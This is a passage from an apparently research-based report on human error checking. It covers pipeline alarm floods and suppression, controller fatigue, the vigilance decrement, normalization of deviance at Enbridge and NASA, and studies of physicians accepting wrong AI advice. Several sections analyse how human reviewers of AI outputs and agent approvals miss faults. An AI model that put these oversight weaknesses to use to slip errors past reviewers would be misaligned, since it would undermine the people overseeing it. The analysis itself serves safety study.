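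**Grouping** puts related alarms together on the screen. It can mean sorting them by priority, as in the Louisiana experiments, or combining several that come from one fault. At Gramercy, a single message that the Garyville pumps had shut down would have made the line balance alarm easier to see. In *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, Datta (2014) tested three layouts on 31 people running a simulated pipeline, at rates of 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. People responded fastest and most accurately with a revised version of the grouped display.

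**Suppression** stops an alarm from appearing even though its condition is present. The NTSB gives the example of an alarm for rising flow just after a controller has started a pipeline, when the controller already knows the flow is rising. Engineers can build suppression into the system, or a controller can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. Suppressed alarms are still recorded in the alarm log, where staff can check them later.

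Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested some of these measures together in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group of 22 worked with unfiltered alarms, and another of 23 had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms and ranked the rest. The two groups made errors at similar rates in two scenarios without an alarm flood. In the third scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood and threatened to overheat the reactor, and the group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors.

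The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably reach significance by chance. The group with filtered alarms also adjusted the cooling less accurately. But the pattern is what we would expect if sorting alarms mainly helps when there are many. The paper also reports longer response times for the group with filtered alarms, but in the flood scenario this was a good result, because response time measured how long a participant kept the temperature under control.

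Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed published evidence in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* and concluded that alarm reduction had been less successful than expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information. An alarm that needs no action may still help explain another. At Marshall, the station's own shutdown and the low-pressure alarms were part of the evidence for a leak, but an engineer might have filtered out either one as an ordinary effect of stopping the line.

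### What US rules require

An alarm system gets worse as people add equipment and change limits, so a single clean-up does not last. In the NTSB's 2005 survey, 26 of the 78 control centres that answered the question had no plan for reviewing their alarms. The NTSB recommended that the regulator require one, and the regulator did so in its 2009 control room rules. The alarm section of the eCFR's *Control room management*, 49 CFR 195.446(e), requires every company that uses SCADA on a hazardous liquid pipeline to have a written alarm management plan and sets out what the plan must cover.

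| Duty | How often |
|---|---|
| Review safety-related alarms to ensure they are accurate and support safe operation | No interval set |
| Identify safety-related points that are off scan (SCADA has stopped collecting them), have inhibited alarms, have given false alarms, or have kept manual values for too long | Every calendar month |
| Verify alarm limits and descriptions | When instruments change or staff calibrate them, and every year |
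| Review the plan itself | Every year |
| Monitor each controller's workload, to ensure enough time to analyse and react to alarms | Every year |
| Correct the problems these checks find | No interval set |

The yearly checks can be up to 15 months apart. The rule sets no maximum number of alarms. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) explains that every pipeline system is unique and refers companies to ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191. Each company therefore decides how many alarms are too many, though PHMSA won't accept current practice alone as proof that a workload is reasonable.

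PHMSA's advice on workload is stricter than the alarm limits in one respect, because companies have to count everything a controller does, including phone calls, visitors, paperwork and shift changes. The Louisiana experiments left out these other tasks. A controller with three other pipelines to run, like Enbridge's operator B1, could be overloaded at an alarm rate that seems manageable by itself.

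PHMSA also counts an alarm as false if it can mislead a controller into thinking a condition exists when it does not. By that definition, a leak alarm caused by column separation belongs in the monthly check. The check gives a company a regular reason to ask why the alarm keeps appearing, before controllers get used to dismissing it.

### When suppression hides a real leak

Suppression reduces the number of alarms, but it relies on someone already knowing what they mean. The controller at Gramercy thought he knew what the line balance alarms meant. If he had been able to shelve them for two hours while the refinery loaded its barge, he would probably not have seen the second alarm at 11:00 p.m.

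Automatic suppression carries a similar risk. Suppose a company starts its line twice a day and hides leak alarms for 30 minutes after each startup, when most of them are false. The alarms would be hidden about 4 percent of the time, but leaks may be more likely during those periods because changes in pressure strain a pipe. Line 6B split about 45 seconds after a controller had raised the pressure at a valve. On a line as busy as 6B, a complete break could lose as much as 250,000 gallons in the half hour before the alarm appeared.

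A hidden alarm can also mislead the next shift's controller, who won't know it was suppressed unless somebody mentions it. The monthly check should find alarms that staff have forgotten to turn back on, and PHMSA expects companies to restore them promptly. But the rule requires the check only once per calendar month, so a company could do one on 1 July and the next on 31 August, almost two months later.

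The NTSB wants alarms for possible loss of product to override all others, which is a reason not to hide them based on the time of day or a controller's guess about the cause. A narrower rule might have worked at Gramercy. After a pump shutdown, the software could have hidden only the line balance alarms with positive numbers, which the controller expected, and still shown him the negative one.

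## How much does fatigue weaken human checking?

Controllers may be less able to handle alarms at 4 a.m. than at noon, but a fixed limit on alarms per ten minutes is the same at both times. When the NTSB visited 12 pipeline companies for its 2005 study, 11 ran rotating 12-hour shifts. Ten of the 18 controllers it interviewed said they disliked working nights or did not get enough sleep.

Fatigue covers at least three problems. People may have slept too little or been awake too long. They may be working against their circadian rhythm, the daily body clock that lowers alertness in the early morning. Or their attention may fade during long monitoring, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This happens even to rested people in the middle of the day. These problems need different remedies, since a longer break between shifts does little for someone whose attention drifts after half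 an hour at a screen.

### Sleepiness through a night shift

The NTSB's letter to the pipeline regulator cites a study of petrochemical workers on 12-hour shifts. At night, their alertness on a 10-point scale fell from 8.1 in the second hour to 5.1 in the tenth. According to *What do petrochemical workers, healthcare workers, and truck drivers have in common?* (Fischer, 2004), 22 men marked how alert they felt on a 10-centimetre line at 9 p.m., 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. on night shifts. By 5 a.m. they had worked ten hours and been awake for longer, and their body clocks were near their lowest point. They were also losing sleep, averaging just over five hours after the second night. The three-point fall therefore has several causes, and Fischer suspects that the monotony of the control rooms also contributed.

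The NTSB adds that the day workers stayed alert throughout their shifts, but in Fischer's account the men felt more alert two hours into their first day shift than ten hours into any day shift.

Other control rooms show the same difference between day and night. *Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* reports on people who direct shipping from control centres. Their average sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 1.7 to 4.0 over a night shift, but only from 1.8 to 2.1 over a morning shift. The study covered just six night shifts, and each was three hours longer than a morning shift.

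### Errors on 12-hour shifts

For evidence on mistakes, as distinct from sleepiness, the NTSB's letter cites a second study. According to the letter, workers on 12-hour shifts made 187 percent more errors and were 66 percent sleepier in their last four hours, but the original paper reports something different.

Rosa, Colligan and Lewis (1989), in *Extended workdays*, tested 24 control room operators at a processing plant before and after the plant changed from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. The operators took short computer tests at work, including one in which they judged logical statements while listening for a signal. After allowing for practice, their model predicted about 0.7 errors per test on the old schedule and about 2.0 on the new one. This 187 percent increase applies to the whole 12-hour schedule, including the first hour of a shift. The predicted rise in sleepiness from the start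 to the end of a night shift was 66 percent over 12 hours, compared with 42 percent over 8 hours.

Tiredness that builds up during a shift can't explain errors that are already there when the shift begins. Rosa and colleagues suggest that fatigue might have accumulated over the seven months since the schedule change, but they accept that something else could explain part of the gap. All the operators had worked the 8-hour schedule first, and there was no comparison group.

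A later analysis casts doubt on the 187 percent figure. *Performance, alertness, and sleep after 3.5 years of 12 h shifts* (Rosa, 1991) followed up 15 of the operators and analysed all three rounds of tests together. It reports no separate effect of the schedule on reasoning errors. Errors rose by about 0.3 percentage points for each hour on shift, by day and by night, from a base of about 11 percent. At that rate, four extra hours would add 1.2 points, raising the error rate by roughly a tenth. The operators also took about 1.6 seconds longer per statement than they had on 8-hour shifts, so they may have stayed accurate by slowing down.

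The closest of these studies to pipeline work, *Performance and alertness on 8 h and 12 h rotating shifts* (Rosa and Bonnet, 1993), compared six workers at a natural gas utility, five of them from the gas control room, on both schedules. On 8-hour shifts they missed between 0.2 and 1.2 percent of the signals in a simple reaction test. On 12-hour shifts they missed 2.7 percent at night and 4.6 percent by day, though they felt sleepier at night. Six people are too few to settle much, but a separate group on 12-hour shifts at another site also missed more signals by day, which suggests that the danger is not confined to the night.

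In a larger 2016 study, Kazemi and colleagues tested 60 petrochemical control room workers who worked seven 12-hour day or night shifts in a row. Cognitive performance declined on both shifts, according to the review *Impact of Shift Work and Long Working Hours on Worker Cognitive Functions*.

| Measure | Day shift: start → end | Night shift: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test score | 106.1 → 102.0 | 104.8 → 94.6 |
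| Responses when none was called for | 0.40 → 0.95 | 0.68 → 1.55 |
| Reaction time (milliseconds) | 228 → 255 | 228 → 244 |

Memory declined more on the night shift, but mistaken responses more than doubled on both shifts, and reactions slowed more on the day shift. *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness* found that sleepiness among petrochemical control room operators rose steadily through the night shift but stayed level or fell during the day shift. A day worker may therefore make more errors without feeling sleepier, so sleepiness is a poor guide to when someone should stop checking.

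### How attention fades within an hour

Attention can fail long before the end of a shift. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to N. H. Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, in which people watched for occasional brief signals and detected fewer of them after the first half hour. In one widely used version, the signal is a double step by a pointer moving round a clock-like dial. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15 percent fall in detections over 30 minutes of monotonous work. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers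 still disagree about its cause.

Detection may decline over time for three main reasons: the observer loses sensitivity (*d′*) to the targets, sets a stricter threshold (*c*) for reporting them, or looks away or daydreams for a while. In early experiments, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter threshold and no loss of sensitivity, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Some researchers have proposed that changes in threshold matter more when events arrive slowly, and changes in sensitivity when they arrive fast. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review, describes the argument that much of the decline comes from stricter thresholds.

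Suppose a reviewer begins the morning with a *d′* of 2 and a neutral threshold. Under signal detection theory, the reviewer catches 84 percent of faults and wrongly flags 16 percent of sound items. If the threshold then rises by half a standard deviation, the reviewer catches only 69 percent of faults and wrongly flags 7 percent of sound items. The reviewer can still tell faults from sound items as well as before, but now misses nearly twice as many faults. A manager who saw only the drop in wrongly flagged items would think the reviewer had improved.

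Rare targets make this worse. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2 to 36 percent. As targets became rarer, people reported fewer of the real ones and also raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change with time on the task, but they became somewhat less willing to report a target, especially when targets were rare.

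At the illustrative rate used earlier, one leak in 10,000 checking periods, pipeline leaks are 200 times rarer than the rarest target in the disk experiment. At one row every two seconds, a person would see a target that rare about once every five and a half hours, so an ordinary laboratory session could hardly test how often people catch one. The hit rate for leaks might be much lower than the experiments suggest, but that is extrapolation.

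Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone interruption, or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

These experiments measure whether people notice a brief signal, which is only part of a controller's job. The staff at Marshall and Huntington Beach noticed their alarms and then explained them away. The vigilance decrement is more relevant to the Main Pass spill, where the controller had readings but no alarm.

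### What the accidents can show

The clearest case of a tired controller is the 1996 pipeline rupture at Fork Shoals, South Carolina, which released about 957,600 gallons of fuel oil. According to the NTSB's letter, the controller had been awake for 17 hours. He had just switched from day to night shifts, and being awake that long is typical of a first night. *A field study of sleep and fatigue* tracked 20 smelter workers on rotating 12-hour shifts and found that both time awake and reported fatigue were highest at the end of the first night shift. Someone who gets up at 7 a.m. and doesn't nap will have been awake for 17 hours by midnight, with much of a night shift still to go.

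Even so, the NTSB said only that the schedule may have contributed to the controller's fatigue. The probable cause included a failure to train controllers to recognize leaks and emergencies, and an untrained controller might have missed the signs even when well rested.

The NTSB's account of the Huntington Beach leak is unusually detailed about sleep. The day controller slept about 4 hours 45 minutes before travelling to the platform. He then worked an 18-hour shift because wildfires had delayed his colleague, and slept about two hours before starting again. He had been up for nearly 12 hours when the first leak alarm sounded at 4:10 p.m.

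The NTSB concluded that acute fatigue had probably affected him, but blamed the wrong response on insufficient training. One of its reasons is unconvincing, that he showed no sign of impairment because he assessed the conditions and took action. A fatigued person can act promptly on a bad judgement, and the NTSB itself lists poor decision-making among the effects of fatigue. The better reason is that the night controller accepted the same explanation, although he had woken at about 2 p.m. and so had been awake for a very different length of time.

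But the finding covers only the day controller, who left the desk at about 6 p.m. His colleague then handled six of the eight alarms. When the night controller restarted the pump at 5:11 a.m., he had been awake for about 15 hours, and it was almost the time of night when Fischer's workers felt least alert. Fatigue could have influenced that decision even if it didn't influence the first.

Marshall is harder to interpret. Both failed startups happened near the end of a 12-hour night shift, and operator C1 found the pressure drop soon after the day shift took over. Fatigue would produce that pattern, but operators A1 and A2 had accepted the wrong explanation at about 6 p.m., and other staff on the morning shift did not question it either. We can't conclude much from the timing without knowing how long each person had slept.

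The regulator's accident database could not fill this gap. In 2000 PHMSA's predecessor searched it and reported that fatigue was not a factor in pipeline accidents. But the data did not include controllers' work schedules, as the NTSB pointed out, so the search could not have found much. The NTSB recommended that the accident form record how long the controller had been on duty and awake, and whether the controller had switched between day and night shifts in the previous two days. *Pipeline Safety* (2005), a PHMSA advisory in the Federal Register, acknowledges that conventional accident reports in many kinds of transport greatly underestimate fatigue because it is hard to detect.

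Even with better forms, measuring the effect of fatigue would require sleep and duty records for the leaks that controllers caught as well as the ones they missed. Suppose controllers who had been awake for more than 16 hours were on duty for 30 percent of missed leaks. That would be alarming if they were on duty for only 10 percent of all leaks, but not if they were on duty for 30 percent.

The NTSB hoped that research under way for the regulator would provide a good estimate of fatigue's effects. *Human Factors Analysis of Pipeline Monitoring and Control Operations* (McCallum and Richard, 2008), the resulting report from the research institute Battelle, drew on more than 200 controllers and supervisors from seven companies. It identified 138 working conditions that can affect a controller's performance, in 11 areas including alertness. Controllers rated how often they encountered each condition,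 and other experienced staff rated how likely it was to contribute to an incident. Companies can use these ratings to decide what to fix first, but the ratings are opinions about risk and don't measure how many more leaks a tired controller misses.

### What the US rule leaves to companies

Federal rules nevertheless require pipeline companies to manage fatigue. The eCFR's text of 49 CFR 195.446(d) sets four duties:

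- Establish shift lengths and rotations that give controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep.
- Educate controllers and supervisors about ways to reduce fatigue, and about how activities off duty contribute to it.
- Train them to recognize its effects.
- Set a maximum limit on controllers' hours, with emergency exceptions if safe operation requires them.

PHMSA's 2005 advisory had suggested a maximum of 12 hours' work in any 24 and at least ten hours between shifts, but the rule sets neither limit. It also lets companies choose how often staff rotate between days and nights. The rule protects time for sleep, but that doesn't guarantee staff will sleep enough. The operators in Rosa's study slept up to two and a half hours less around their 12-hour night shifts, though they had about 12 hours off between shifts.

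Beta's policy required an opportunity for eight hours' sleep, which its normal 12-hour shifts allowed. The arrangement failed when one person was late, because nobody else was there to take the desk. In such a case, a spare person does more to protect sleep than a written limit. After the spill, Beta planned to add a third control operator to each crew for a three-year trial.

None of these four duties limits how long a controller can watch a screen without a break. The advisory had suggested relief periods during shifts, but the rule does not mention them. Training people to recognize fatigue may not be an adequate substitute for breaks, because some day workers made more errors even though their sleepiness changed little.

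### Long reviews in office hours

A company that has people review AI outputs only during the day avoids the steep rise in sleepiness before dawn, the short daytime sleep that follows a night shift, and probably the largest losses of memory. Long days would still be risky because errors also rose over 12-hour day shifts. Even on a short day, the vigilance decrement would remain, so a rested reviewer who starts at 9 a.m. could be catching fewer faults by 9:30, particularly if nearly everything they read is correct.

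The size of the drop would be uncertain. Laboratory signals disappear in a moment, but a reviewer can reread a line of code. Reviewers also set their own pace, so as they tire they might slow down, as Rosa's operators apparently did, or start to skim. Someone approving an AI agent's actions one after another has less control over the pace.

Short breaks are easy to try. Feedback is harder to provide, because a reviewer who misses a fault may never hear about it. Even without knowing how many faults its reviewers miss, a company can hand out work in random order and track how much of it they object to. If that share falls as a session goes on, the reviewers have probably become more reluctant to object or stopped looking as closely.

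## How does skipping a required check become normal?

Even a rested controller may skip a required check because colleagues have often done so without trouble. At Marshall, the staff twice pumped for longer than Enbridge's ten-minute limit, and one controller told investigators that they had become used to exceeding it. The NTSB called this a "culture of deviance", an idea it took from research on the loss of a space shuttle.

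### How NASA came to accept a warning

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas burned through it. Engineers had been dealing with O-ring problems since the late 1970s. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* describes how they added a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. The shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

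In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why managers who had the information and the warning still went ahead with the launch. She found that they had made a disastrous mistake but had not committed misconduct. Over the preceding years, insiders had repeatedly seen evidence that something was wrong and had come to accept it, a process Vaughan named the normalization of deviance.

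NASA's standard for acceptable risk on the shuttle loosened through a repeated cycle. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. If the shuttle came back, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. The standard was conservative in 1977 and very risky by 1986, although nobody had ever decided to move it that far.

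Small increases in what staff accept add up quickly. Suppose a control room has a ten-minute limit, and each exception runs a quarter longer than the last one staff accepted. The first exception lasts twelve and a half minutes, and the eighth lasts an hour, about as long as the first startup at Marshall, though no step added more than twelve minutes.

Normalization differs from carelessness because people notice the problem and discuss it. They deviate openly because their group accepts it, whereas someone who deliberately breaks a rule typically hides it, knowing that colleagues would disapprove. At Marshall, staff used recorded phone lines to discuss running past the limit.

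According to the magazine Astronomy, the dominant explanation of Challenger until Vaughan's book appeared was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts. Its supporters pointed out that the engineers who gave the warning worked for an outside firm, and that NASA was overconfident because it had never lost anyone in flight. Groupthink could also describe the phone call before the second startup at Marshall. But it mainly concerns what happens within one group, while normalization requires a history of deviations. The controller's remark that staff were used to exceeding the limit is evidence of such a history.

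Enbridge's staff broke a written rule, but the website Psych Safety summarizes Vaughan as finding that nobody at NASA did. Officials there accepted the damage through the formal review before each flight, so they were conforming to their organization's norms. The NTSB describes the same research as showing that NASA kept flying in violation of requirements, a description that fits Enbridge better. An audit that compares conduct with the written rules could catch Enbridge's kind of deviance, but it might miss NASA's, because the official standard itself had changed.

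### A limit written after a spill

Enbridge's limit dates from the 1991 rupture of Line 3 at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, when controllers in Edmonton also blamed column separation and kept pumping. According to the NTSB's factual report on Marshall, the first sign of that rupture was an increase in pump power at 12:20 p.m., and the shutdown came at about 1:31 p.m. The oil polluted a tributary of the Mississippi, and the cleanup cost $7.5 million.

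The company, then called Lakehead Pipe Line, agreed with the US regulator to add a rule to its manual. If pressures or flows were abnormal and the controller faced a situation "for which a reason cannot be established" within ten minutes, the controller had to shut the line down and isolate it until staff had resolved the problem. The procedure also required the controller to check the line's past readings for signs of a leak.

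The wording of the time limit left a large gap. Taken literally, it would have let the staff at Grand Rapids carry on pumping because they had an explanation for their readings, even though it was wrong.

By 2010 a separate procedure for suspected column separation had closed that gap. If the controller could not restore the column within ten minutes, he had to shut down and isolate the line, and the shift lead had to alert field staff, who would look for a leak. If they found none, only the on-call supervisor could permit a restart. If the control room staff had followed this procedure at Marshall, field staff might have been looking for a leak before dawn. The control room staff asked the supervisor for permission before the second startup, but they skipped the inspection that should have come first.

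The analyst called the alarm "false", which allowed a restart under the leak alarm procedure. The same event so came under two procedures, and the staff followed the less demanding one. The NTSB found that different groups at Enbridge had written the alarm procedures in inconsistent language, and that managers had not forbidden staff to use unapproved procedures.

### How the limit wore away

The draft procedure staff borrowed at Marshall dated from May 2010, when Enbridge sent it to the control room for review. Under the draft, a controller dealing with a known column separation would first calculate how long the pipe should take to refill. The ten-minute limit would start only after that time had passed.

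The staff pumped for longer than even the draft allowed. The shift lead's estimate of 20 minutes for refilling would have allowed 30 minutes of pumping in total. Because the draft required the calculation before startup, the pumps should have stopped by about 4:34 a.m. Instead, the staff began estimating after the line was running, and the pumps ran until 5:03. At the flow rate that operator B1 reported, the extra 29 minutes sent roughly 190,000 gallons into the line.

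The draft also brought Enbridge closest to what happened at NASA. If managers had approved it, pumping for half an hour into a suspected void could have become the official standard for pipelines with a known column separation. To apply it, staff would only have had to treat a suspected separation as a known one, as they did that night.

Other required steps had lapsed too. Enbridge required controllers to record every abnormal operating condition in a database, including suspected column separation and communication failure. Operator A1 told investigators that he had not recorded the conditions at Marshall because he did not see them as abnormal. A valve on Line 6B lost communication on and off from 22 July to 4 August, and none of the controllers who ran the line in that period recorded it, according to the NTSB. These omissions were small, but they left the company with fewer records that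 could reveal a pattern.

It is less certain how widespread the habit was. The NTSB relies on one controller's statement, the two startups and the use of the draft. It gives no count of earlier breaches, and the same shift decided on both startups based on one diagnosis. "Culture" may be the right word, but a count of breaches from the control room's logs would have been much better evidence.

### The managers who relied on it

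While some staff treated the limit as flexible, Enbridge's managers relied on it. They believed even a rupture would have limited consequences, because nobody would pump into it for more than ten minutes. Ten minutes at Line 6B's usual flow is about 83,000 gallons, and operators pumped more than eight times that during the two startups.

Ten days before the rupture, an Enbridge vice president told a congressional committee that the control room's response "can be almost instantaneous" (quoted from the investigation's files in Munroe, 2012, *Enbridge's Kalamazoo Disaster*). The vice president may well have believed it, since the ten-minute limit was a written rule and large leaks were rare. But a manager who thinks a spill will last ten minutes has less reason to pay for other safeguards, so the unreported breaches could have weakened those safeguards as well as the rule.

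Munroe also found a 1998 letter in which a Lakehead manager asked the regulator to close an order concerning Line 3 and promised that training would keep staff aware of the line's history. He was also the regional manager who approved a third startup in 2010. Munroe suggests he had forgotten the lesson, which may be unfair, because much of the letter is about cracks, corrosion and the repair programme, and the passages Munroe quotes do not mention the ten-minute rule.

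Forgetting can't explain everything. MBS analyst B had 20 years of experience as a controller and was presumably already working when Line 3 ruptured. Knowing about one accident may have little effect after many later occasions when column separation really was the cause.

### What a run of harmless breaches can show

Controllers who broke the limit benefited immediately, because the oil kept moving and nobody had to call out field staff or wait for permission to restart. If they obeyed it and the pipe turned out to be sound, the shutdown looked like wasted time, and the controller who ordered it might have to explain the delay. In their experience, breaking the limit therefore turned out better nearly every time, even if it wasn't worth the risk overall.

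Take the earlier illustration in which a missed leak costs as much as 500 shutdowns. Suppose also that on one in every 250 occasions when staff pump past the limit, the pipe is really broken. A breach then has an expected cost of two shutdowns, twice the cost of obeying. If a control room breaks the limit once a month, this is how likely it is to have got away with it every time:

| Time since the first breach | Breaches | Chance that none has caused harm |
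|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 95% |
| 5 years | 60 | 79% |
| 10 years | 120 | 62% |
| 19 years | 228 | 40% |

The last row covers the time between Grand Rapids and Marshall. A control room following this costly policy would have a 40 percent chance of finishing that period with a perfect record. Most controllers would see only the breaches on their own shifts, so their personal records would look even better.

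A run of harmless breaches is some evidence that the risk is low, but much less than people tend to think. After 100 in a row, the true risk could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In the illustration, stopping is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2 percent. To rule out a risk higher than that, the staff would need about 1,500 harmless breaches in a row, which would take 125 years at one a month. The same arithmetic applies to someone who switches off an AI agent's approval prompts after a hundred harmless ones.

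The calculation assumes that the risk is the same each time staff break the limit. If they do so only when they have good independent evidence that the pipe is sound, the risk could be far lower, and a long safe record might reflect good judgement.

### When breaking a rule is sensible

That possibility is the basis of the best objection to the idea of a "culture of deviance". Written rules never cover every situation, and experienced people often keep a system working by adapting them. The ten-minute limit did not suit a pipeline that staff had deliberately drained. At the flow rate that operator B1 reported, it would have taken about 25 minutes to replace the 632 cubic metres that staff thought had drained from Line 6B. Under the procedure for suspected column separation, anyone refilling a pipe that empty would have had to stop, isolate the line and send people to look for a leak, even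 if they knew where the oil had gone.

So the draft procedure addressed a real problem, and circulating it for review was a sensible way to fix the rule. The NTSB goes too far when it says no system can operate safely once departing from procedures has become the norm, because following a wrong procedure can also be dangerous. But this defence covers only pipelines that staff know they have drained, and on Line 6B they had no independent evidence of where the oil was.

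A second objection is that deviance looks obvious only in hindsight. Investigators who search for broken rules after an accident usually find some, and would probably find some at a company that had no accident. The NTSB had no such company to compare with Enbridge.

Vaughan dealt with hindsight in the NASA case by retelling the decision from the managers' and engineers' point of view, using what they knew at the time. The same approach works fairly well for Marshall. People could see that ten minutes had passed, and that the staff were using a draft, without knowing about the rupture. Hindsight adds the knowledge that this mattered that night.

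Enbridge said in its defence that it had "met or exceeded" all applicable standards, the Canadian news site The Tyee reported in 2012. The NTSB partly agreed, saying the company had followed the regulator's rules in its pipeline operations. But the regulator, PHMSA, had just accused Enbridge of 24 violations, 11 of them for failing to follow its own procedures during the shutdown and startups. Whichever view is right, a company can pass an inspection of its written procedures while its staff do something else.

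### Telling adaptation from erosion before an accident

The staff used the draft procedure on two pipelines in 2010, first on the deliberately drained one and then on Line 6B. Comparing the two cases suggests questions that control room staff could ask before anyone knows the outcome.

| Question | Drained pipeline | Line 6B |
|---|---|---|
| Do we know the cause from evidence other than the readings in doubt? | Yes, staff had drained it themselves | No |
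| Do we know where the missing oil is? | Yes, in storage tanks | No, they inferred that it had drained away |
| Did we set a stopping point before starting? | The draft required one | No, they estimated it while pumping |
| Have the people who rely on the rule approved this exception? | No, the procedure was still a draft | No |

The first two questions matter most. The time limit was meant to contain the damage from a wrong diagnosis. On the drained pipeline, staff could safely extend it because they knew the cause directly. On Line 6B, they calculated the extension from the diagnosis, so if the diagnosis was wrong, the limit was wrong too. An exception is probably erosion if it removes a safeguard by assuming that the danger is absent.

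The answer to the fourth question is the same for both pipelines, and the first exception probably made the second easier. Someone had already used the draft without trouble, so the staff could turn to it when they wanted a reason to keep pumping. Even a sensible exception should therefore have written limits.

These questions come from looking back at one accident, so they need testing on exceptions that ended well. Part of that test is fairly easy because SCADA records log the times of alarms and pump commands, so a company can measure how long the pumps ran after each leak alarm without relying on staff to report it. If the pumps rarely run past the limit, and then only briefly and on drained pipelines, the rule probably lacks an exception it needs, and the company should add one. If the overruns grow from two minutes to five and then to twenty, and staff give a different reason each time,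 they are gradually abandoning the limit.

After Marshall, Enbridge retrained its staff on the ten-minute limit and barred controllers and supervisors from overriding approved procedures. It also gave on-call managers specific questions to ask. The effect of the retraining will probably fade as staff keep seeing alarms that turn out to be harmless. The questions may last longer, because a manager who has to ask where the missing oil went can't approve a restart just because the last one did no harm. Managers who rely on the limit also need to see how often staff exceed it, or they will keep planning for spills that last only ten minutes.

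## How well do people catch errors in AI outputs?

Accident files cannot show what share of errors controllers catch, but experiments can measure this for people who review AI outputs. The researchers know which outputs are wrong, sometimes because they planted the errors, so they can count how many people catch. They mostly look for cases where people accept a wrong answer, rather than reject a correct one as happened at Marshall.

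Automation bias is much older than language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job leaves a person to monitor the system and take over when it fails, but removes the daily practice they need to do this well. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security auditors, describes two errors that later research identified. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag.

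According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military traced both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. But attention does not seem to be the whole problem, because in several recent experiments, people whose only task was to judge an AI's answer still accepted many wrong ones.

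### Physicians with faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could choose to consult a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases. For the group whose recommendations contained errors, those figures were 73.3 and 76.1 percent.

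Those averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If its members did as well as the control group on those three, their first choice was right in only about 62 percent of the cases with errors. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the second group never saw the errors.

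No group in this trial worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

The most detailed figures come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each, for 736 decisions in all. Each physician first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts make it possible to separate the decisions where the AI was right from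 those where it was wrong:

| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The physicians therefore caught about a third of the AI's errors, and would have done better on those questions without it. Chanda and colleagues argue that this was not automation bias, a term they reserve for near-total deference, because the physicians kept 31 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Wrong advice still led the physicians to abandon the other 17, or about a third.

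Even so, the AI helped overall, because it was right seven times in eight. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones wrong, nearly five corrections for each new error. The ratio was about 15 to one in a lung pathology trial where the AI's errors were much rarer. Eight pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with AI, or 2.3 percent. With its help the pathologists corrected 477 readings and got 32 wrong that they had got right alone. They adopted an error from the AI in only 12 of those 32. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well people check, since they can gain from a good system while missing many of its mistakes.

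Physicians may also behave differently in a clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared notes written by physicians with and without AI assistance. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the AI's assessments, but the result would be the same if they had ignored the AI.

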